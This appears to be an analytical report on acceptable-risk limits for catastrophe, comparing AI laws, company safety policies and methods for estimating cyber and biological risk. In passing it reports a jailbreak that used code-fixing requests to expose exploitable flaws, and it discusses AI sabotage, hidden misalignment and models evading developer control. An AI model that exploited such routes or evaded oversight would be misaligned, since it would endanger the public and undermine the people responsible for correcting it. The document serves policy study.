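Planners of missions to bring rocks back from Mars have set a limit on the chance that Martian material escapes, rather than on the chance of a catastrophe that might follow. *Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection* notes that nobody knows whether Mars has ever had life, and NASA policy requires the containment of anything unsterilised. Under the proposed criterion, the chance that an unsterilised particle escapes must be less than one in a million.

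If an escape were certain to kill everyone, this limit would permit 8,000 expected deaths. But an escaped particle would cause a catastrophe only if it carried something alive, which then spread on Earth and proved deadly worldwide. If each of those three steps had a 1 in 100 chance, the risk of catastrophe would be 1 in a trillion, or 0.008 expected deaths. Those chances are invented, and nobody has data to replace them. Engineers can test seals and filters, however, which is a good reason to set the limit on release. The European Science Foundation (2012) covers the route from release to harm in a separate part of its study of sample return.

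The foundation also said that releasing an unsterilised particle larger than 0.05 micrometres is unacceptable "under any circumstances", as quoted in Science 2.0's *Eager to return Mars rocks*, a critic's comment on NASA's plans. The critic adds that even very fine air filters let a few particles through and are tested only down to 0.12 micrometres. No laboratory can therefore show that it meets the foundation's rule, which is absolute, like the Delaney Clause. A one in a million criterion, by contrast, allows for some chance that containment fails.

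Both the particle size and the probability depend on current knowledge, such as how small a living cell can be, so the foundation advised agencies to re-evaluate them regularly, according to Science 2.0's *NASA please take more care with Mars samples*. NASA (2022) describes successive layers of containment from the surface of Mars to the Earth, and *Mars sample return campaign* (2026) proposes biological tests and a statistical framework for deciding when a sample is safe enough to leave the laboratory.

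### Limits proposed for AI

Few researchers have named an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, derives one from nuclear safety in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown, the limit for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

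This makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, tightening the limit in proportion to the death toll would give 1 in 80 trillion a year. Russell therefore bases his range on a judgement that extinction should be clearly rarer than a reactor accident, rather than on the number of deaths. The range happens to match the natural risk in the asteroid test. This gives it some appeal as a ceiling, because a technology at the limit would roughly double a danger humanity already lives with.

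Economists have set much higher limits by counting AI's possible benefits, such as the 4.9 percent in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner also give a limit of 0.28 percent, which corresponds to a risk aversion of about 1.5 in their model. If the immediate risk is only 0.003 percent but people might be unable to correct the AI, leading to extinction 50 years later, the limit for that delayed extinction is 1.2 percent, because the model discounts distant losses.

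| Proposal | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9%, once | 390 million | Faster economic growth |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of about 1.5 | 0.28%, once | 22 million | Faster economic growth |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion a year | 80 to 8 a year | Stricter than the limit for a meltdown |
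| Kent, for any technology | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year | Policy on nuclear waste |

The proposals differ mainly because the economists ask what risk people would take in return for great wealth, while Kent asks what risk is too small to matter and Russell asks what risk a regulator should allow. Only Kent's figure is low enough to call negligible, and no developer could demonstrate a risk that low.

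Published estimates of the danger are far above Russell's limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent in September 2026. Spread evenly, 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, or a million times Russell's looser figure. If Hubinger's estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 1,000 times that figure.

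These comparisons need risks measured over the same period. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell compares engineers' estimates of 60 or 70 percent with the yearly nuclear limit and says that AI is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Those estimates have no stated period. If 60 percent is the total risk over 20 years, the yearly risk is about 4.5 percent, and the factor is roughly 450,000.

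The estimates are also opinions, and a sceptic may object that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares this situation to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against launching had no large trials to rely on either, and officials still had to decide using the rough judgements available. For a risk this large, even a small chance that the worried researchers are right matters. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who is unsure how worried to be, calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation, and gives this as a reason for mathematicians to work on safety (Gowers 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

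The argument-failure formula hardly affects estimates as high as 10 percent, but it would matter a lot if a company reported that its model met Russell's limit. If the company's safety case had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, the risk would stay below the limit of 1 in 100 million only if the chance of extinction given a flaw were below 1 in a million. The collider physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic rays, and Bethe to the energy that hot air loses. AI developers have no natural record of comparable systems, so they would have to support the 1 in a million figure in some other way.

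## What do current AI rules and company policies require?

None of the main laws and company policies on frontier AI sets a probability of catastrophe above which a company must withhold a model. The American state laws require companies to publish safety plans and follow them. European rules and a 2024 international pledge go further by expecting companies to stop if they find a risk unacceptable, but each company decides which risks are unacceptable. Most companies base their thresholds on what a model can do, and three of the leading ones allow themselves to change those thresholds if a rival crosses them first.

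### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

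This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, so it is not a risk threshold. Its two measures of severity also don't quite match, since at $10 million per statistical life, 50 deaths are valued at $500 million, half the property damage that the law treats as catastrophic.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their capability thresholds, the safeguards they apply when a model may be dangerous, and how they review both before deployment. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must follow their own framework and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law does not forbid deploying a model that poses such a risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue.

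Each company therefore decides whether to consider costs and benefits. The legislature wrote in its findings that AI policy should balance the technology's benefits against material risks, but it did not make this a test for deployment. A company can also legally change its framework at any time, even to weaken its own limit, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's one ban prohibits large developers from deploying a frontier model in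 New York without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers owners, addresses and contact details, and the fine for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

The version New York's legislature first passed was much stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, and the attorney general could seek an injunction. The amended law covers somewhat smaller disasters, but it drops the ban and the injunctions and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts.

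In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened a group of experts to work out a policy. That effort led to SB 53.

Both bans would have been closer to cost-benefit balancing than to a no-harm threshold. Unless a statute excludes costs, courts often judge whether a risk is "unreasonable" by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. A company could therefore have argued that a safeguard was too expensive or that its model was too useful to delay. American chemicals law has excluded costs from the meaning of "unreasonable" since 2016, but only because Congress wrote that exclusion into the statute.

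Governor Hochul objected that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That is a fair complaint about the bill's word "unreasonable", because a company could not know before a release what a court would later consider unreasonable. A more precise limit would also have addressed her objection.

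### Europe and the Seoul pledge

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to reduce risk as far as is technically feasible, and the risk that remains must be "acceptable". This rule covers systems used in sensitive settings, such as screening job applicants, and a model does not fall under it just by being powerful. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The Act describes these as large-scale effects on areas such as public health, safety and security, but sets no numerical threshold for them.

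The details are in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). A signatory must decide in advance what would make each systemic risk acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of capability, and must allow a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

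That is a threshold on paper, but the Code lets the company choose the limit it must obey, whereas a legislature or an agency chooses it in most of the regimes described earlier. The company can therefore consider its own costs when it chooses the tier, even if it cannot use them as an excuse afterwards. The European Commission can challenge the company's choice. From August 2026, the Act lets it fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and it can ask them to restrict or recall a model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give officials no comparable power.

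The companies had made a similar promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge has no exception for cost or competition, so it reads like a ceiling. But it is voluntary, and again each company chooses its own threshold, which it can define by capabilities instead of risk.

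### Washington and the Manchester Compact

No federal statute in the United States limits the risk of catastrophe from AI. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The draft it came from uses the same figures as the state laws, 50 casualties or $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have fined companies up to $1 million per violation per day. These measures are stronger ways to enforce a company's plan, but the company would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

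The act was still a bill on 1 December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic co-author was rewriting it and might proceed without her Republican partner. The new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

In June 2026 the White House nevertheless imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to shut down two of its frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials were reacting to a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #173* (2026), the jailbreak was a request to fix faulty code, and the fixes also reveal how an attacker could exploit the faults. The models were still offline a week later, and officials said they could return once Anthropic fixed the problem. Mowshowitz thought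 a fix was impossible because a model that can repair code must be able to find its weaknesses. He added that older models easily found the same ones.

Officials had no statutory limit to apply, so Anthropic could not have checked beforehand whether its model complied. Officials also didn't have to show that the danger outweighed the cost of the shutdown. With a published threshold, the two sides could have argued about whether the model exceeded it, rather than only about one flaw.

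Britain wants an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, would sign in November 2027. It has four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
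- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The technology serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also wants countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. Read literally, this would be an absolute rule, like the Delaney Clause on food additives, because no benefit could justify losing control. But every advanced system may carry some risk of losing control, and the proposal does not say how low a risk is acceptable. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards, which may be more specific, before the next G20 meeting. American support is doubtful. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

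### When would the companies stop?

Because governments leave it to companies to set the limit, the companies' own policies matter a great deal. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came closest to setting a ceiling. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policy as defining capability levels and the safeguards each required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause. This promise was never quite unconditional, and by October 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

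Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on 24 February 2026. It will no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one that is comparable or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The policy's appendix on competitors keeps a narrower commitment to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders review some of these reports.

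Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions because of the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the change as a refusal to bind the company in advance. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

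Critics saw version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that some outsiders now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. In a second post, subtitled *Dive Into The Details*, he adds that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and he calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He also points out that Anthropic presents its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep the world safe, so if it does less than it recommends, its safeguards are not enough by its own account.

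Anthropic reasonably argues that one company's pause might not make anyone safer. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is difficult, and competition is the main reason it is difficult. A commitment that lapses when rivals catch up gives the public little protection in the situation it was written for. It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which has no such exception. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic made the change, and it required only a published justification.

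The policy still contains capability thresholds, and Anthropic must still decide whether each model has reached them. The April version set the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and Anthropic has since revised it. In November 2026 the company judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz disputes that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, perhaps as much as 3, although the estimate concerned a newer internal model. Mowshowitz accepts the company's other main judgements, including that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the second threshold for biological weapons. Later that month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated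 part of the policy.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words rather than numbers, although Anthropic describes its new reports as quantifying risk. It says that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is "low", and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". A reader cannot tell whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. That is a 1,000-fold difference, and the limits discussed earlier differ by even more.

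The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about harm. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the level in the state laws. It has two thresholds for each type of danger. A model with "high" capability, such as one that gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, needs safeguards before release. A model with "critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further work until it has specified adequate safeguards.

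OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse than Anthropic's, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

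Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on model capabilities. Under the February 2025 version, which the company revised that September, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a governance body approves its safety case. The case must show that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an "acceptable" level, which the framework does not define. The company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them. Its first framework, in 2024, explicitly mentioned balancing risk reduction against access and innovation.

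### Marginal risk

All three companies' exceptions are based on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists. If a rival's model already helps novices make a weapon, an attacker who cannot use the company's model will use the rival's. Withholding the company's model then prevents little harm and deprives its customers of whatever good it would do them. A delay is also less likely to pass the break-even test, because it will probably reduce the chance of disaster by much less than it would if the rival's model were unavailable.

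This reasoning is sound for one company deciding alone. Regulators of carcinogens reason in a similar way, but a factory's emissions are just as harmful when the factory next door emits the same substance. An attacker, however, may need only one AI model, so a second model can appear to add no risk.

When every company reasons this way, together they can create a risk that none of them has to justify. Suppose two companies each have a model that alone would create a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and having both models doesn't raise that chance. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the public faces a 1 percent risk. A government that can bind both companies should compare that 1 percent with the risk if both held back.

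A baseline that moves with each release also hides gradual growth in risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack starts at 1 in 10,000, and companies allow any release that raises the current risk by no more than 10 percent. After 25 releases that each add the full 10 percent, the risk is about 1 in 920, almost eleven times the starting level, although every release passed the test. A limit of twice the original risk would have blocked the eighth release.

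A comparable model may also add more risk than its developer assumes. If five companies offer equally capable models, and each has an independent 10 percent chance that someone breaks its safeguards, the chance that at least one fails is 41 percent. The fifth model alone adds almost 7 percentage points. A developer can justify a release by pointing to a competitor's comparable model only if that model's safeguards have already failed or never existed.

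How much these problems matter depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures its "high" threshold for biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so newer AI models cannot make the threshold harder to reach, although its exception for rivals allows them to be considered at the next step. SB 53 excludes information that people can already find in a substantially similar form, but only from sources other than large general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion because another company's chatbot gives similar information, though it might have an argument if someone had copied the chatbot's answers onto a public website.

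Anthropic's risk reports partly address this problem. According to Mowshowitz, they are meant to describe the total danger candidly, even when a model adds little to it. That would help legislators see when the total is rising, but it does not oblige anyone to stop.

### What an outside assessment found

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

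A company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies that it accepts whatever risk remains, but outsiders cannot see what that tolerance is or notice when it changes. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation, and that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

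The low scores partly reflect the criteria used. The assessors work for SaferAI, which had proposed the model framework behind the criteria, and one of them helped write both. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company's written policy may differ from its practice. They also think low marks may be natural in such a young field. But a company that combined the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 51 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

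Risk tolerance may be an exception. In the assessment's section on risk analysis and evaluation, even the best practices combined scored only 28 percent, compared with 75 percent for governance. Companies can copy a bank's risk officer or audit committee, but they have found it much harder, or less attractive, to say what chance of catastrophe they would accept. The assessment also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the highest-scoring framework still contained the promise to pause.

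The table classifies each of these instruments. "Company threshold" means that the company must stop at a limit, but chooses the limit itself.

| Instrument | Status | When must a company hold a model back? | Can costs, benefits or rivals count? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, if the framework allows it | Disclosure only, with a duty to follow the framework |
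| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California, or if it has not filed a disclosure statement | As in California | Disclosure only, with a duty to follow the framework |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced before taking effect | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Probably costs and benefits | Balancing |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Probably costs and benefits | Balancing |
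| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; signing the Code is voluntary | If the company judges a systemic risk unacceptable | When the company sets its criteria | Company threshold |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, since 2024 | If it cannot keep risk below its "intolerable" level | When the company sets the level | Company threshold |
| US federal law | No statute; FRONTIER Act still a bill | No general rule | No general rule | None; the bill would add disclosure and audits |
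| Manchester Compact | Proposed for November 2027 | Not specified | Not specified | Principles, mostly on control and disclosure |
| Anthropic's policy | Version 3.3, May 2026 | If it leads the field and considers the risk significant | Rivals' models can remove the duty | Hybrid |
| OpenAI's framework | Version of April 2025 | If a model reaches a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Rivals' releases can loosen safeguards | Hybrid |
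| Google DeepMind's framework | Version of February 2025, since revised | If safeguards leave an unacceptable increase in risk | Adoption may depend on rivals | Hybrid |

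## Can AI risk be estimated well enough to apply a limit?

A company that promised to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 would have to find out whether its next model met that limit. Tests measure what a model can do, such as how often it completes a simulated break-in, but none directly measures the probability of catastrophe. Analysts have to estimate how much harm those abilities would lead to in the real world.

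### From a risk limit to a test score

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds by using a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI system's abilities to harm. A regulator or company would first choose a risk threshold. Analysts would then use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold, and the company would adopt that level as its capability threshold. It could then test each new AI system against the capability threshold without estimating the risk from scratch.

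Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator lets AI add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. If ten groups each attempt one attack a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, a model that doubles each group's chance reaches the limit. The capability threshold would then be doubling a novice's chance of success. But if a hundred groups were trying, the same model would add ten times the permitted risk, even though its test results would be the same.

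Koessler and colleagues thought such estimates were too unreliable to determine decisions, so they wanted risk thresholds only to inform them. There were few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge was split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too loose given the estimates, if the model's benefits were large or the company had good reason to distrust the estimates. This approach is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it means the limit is not yet binding.

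Capability thresholds have become common since Koessler and colleagues wrote. Three companies had published them then, and by December 2025 nine of twelve published safety policies included them. Under Europe's Code of Practice, signatories must now model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. The evidence has improved most for cyberattacks.

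### A calculation for cyberattacks

The most complete public attempt to turn company thresholds into a common measure of harm is by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*), the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the average harm from a success (*h*). They subtract the harm that attackers would cause without AI and add up the differences:

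added harm = Σ (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀),

where 1 marks the values with AI and 0 those without. Finally, they scale the result by how widely the company releases the model.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack and judge how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add if anyone could use it online. The table shows four of the ten.

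| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
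| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
| All ten kinds | | | | | $67.9 billion |

In the ransomware row, AI adds 5,000 attempts, of which 3,000 succeed. The 60 percent success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task, in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the rate by multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage of an attack. This gave 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the test result, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

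The calculation covers only the extra attempts. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, the ransomware row would grow by $20 billion. The calculation also leaves out defensive AI. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the more common kinds of crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

| Release of the model | Added harm a year, central estimate | Range from the uncertainty in total cybercrime |
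|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that makes an incident catastrophic under California's SB 53. The estimated harm from public release exceeds that amount across the whole range, even with filters. The estimated harm from release to vetted customers stays below it, but depends on guesses about how well vetting works. If vetting let through 5 percent of the harm rather than about half a percent, the central estimate would be $3.4 billion.

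The comparison is loose in any case, because SB 53 concerns single incidents and 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing. Only two of the ten kinds of attack average more than $1 billion per attack. The paper's inputs imply that AI would add about a 1 in 380 chance per year of such an attack, which is closer to the kind of estimate needed to apply a limit on catastrophic risk. They also imply about seven attacks of that size per year without AI, which researchers could check against actual incidents.

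A limit of $1 billion would not help anyone choose a capability threshold here either. The calculation gives $49.9 billion even for a model that never completes the simulated takeover, because the assumptions about phishing and fraud stay the same. Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed threshold separately, and would keep it even if the dollar figures changed. Under their proposal, a company would need stronger safeguards once its model completed the whole takeover even once within a fixed computing budget, which no model did before 2026. Even the field with the best data still lacks the link that Koessler and colleagues wanted between a limit on harm and a test score.

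### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but decline to put numbers in it. Cybercrime analysts can correct their estimates using breach reports, but successful sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a usable record of how many groups attempt them, how often those attempts succeed or how many people the attacks kill.

The tests also give conflicting results. Leading models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, while experts average about 22 percent. In Anthropic's trials of whole tasks, people helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences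 may be noise.

Carrying out an attack also takes more than knowledge. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of working out what to do and a 1 percent chance of then carrying it out in a laboratory. Perfect advice on the planning would raise the overall chance only from 0.5 to 1 percent. That is reassuring while laboratory work stays hard, but new AI tools are starting to automate some of it, and existing tests do not directly measure the final stage of an attack. There is still no set of expert estimates for each stage that is measured against a clear baseline and accepted by more than one company. A research consortium led by FAR.AI is working on this for the European Union.

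For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the speed of progress instead of estimating harm. The limit is reached when progress runs at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate adds 12 extra months of progress, as does a year at double the rate, which is Anthropic's own threshold. On an index of test scores, Anthropic's models improved at 2.66 times the earlier rate in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, which added about seven extra months. Anyone can check this limit from published scores, but a company could lower its measured speed by delaying a release, and the limit does not establish how much danger faster progress brings.

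### Scenarios and networks

Anterola and colleagues use a scenario method, in which analysts describe particular attackers and targets and estimate what happens at each step. A team at Berkeley prefers to model the conditions that many attacks share. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues criticised companies' cyber thresholds for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and for treating a model as risky above a line and safe below it. They found a few numerical thresholds, such as the developer Magic's threshold of a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubling an attacker's productivity but later removed it.

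They recommend Bayesian networks, which link uncertain facts by stating how the probability of one depends on the others. Take a network with two facts: whether an AI writes phishing messages as well as an expert does, and whether an employee falls for one. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that the AI is that good, and that employees fall for 10 percent of expert messages and 2 percent of ordinary ones. The chance that a message works is then

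0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 4.4 percent.

If a new test raises the first probability to 80 percent, the result rises to 8.4 percent. A full network makes the same calculation for dozens of linked facts, including defences. It could output the probability that the risk is "intolerable", but people would still have to decide what counts as intolerable.

Bayesian networks and scenario models both become harder to use as analysts add detail. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no outcome with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. Standard networks also cannot represent loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other. Scenario models usually assume that their inputs are independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

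The September 2026 workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compares the two methods using the views of 22 experts. Scenarios are better for finding the step at which a safeguard would help most, and networks are better for judging whether a combination of conditions crosses a threshold. Nobody has validated either method against real events, because the catastrophes they model have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models side by side, as climate scientists do. Models that give different estimates of total damage may still identify the same safeguard as best.

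Analysts can cover only some of the ways that AI might cause harm, so the workshop's participants thought that many current estimates were lower bounds. Such an estimate can show that a model's risk exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within one.

### What "very low" means

Developers have to judge the risk anyway, and Anthropic has published the most such judgments. It rated the risk of sabotage (harmful actions the model takes on its own) by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April 2026, it judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In June, it corrected the summary of a safety document for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

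The verdicts include no probabilities, so "not negligible" implies an unspecified minimum probability. People outside the company also can't tell how serious the slip in June was, because there is no published boundary between the two phrases.

In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These labels don't show whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another revision in the same Anthropic report. Anthropic disclosed that the filters had not covered exchanges with contractors for eleven months, and it downgraded a safety verdict from February that had rested partly on this safeguard.

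A risk rating can stay the same while the evidence changes, as happened with the risk from automated research. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that scores on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers rose from 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 to 62.8 percent for an unreleased model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is, notes that the rating stayed at "low", but with less conviction because the company's best tests had become too easy to distinguish between models.

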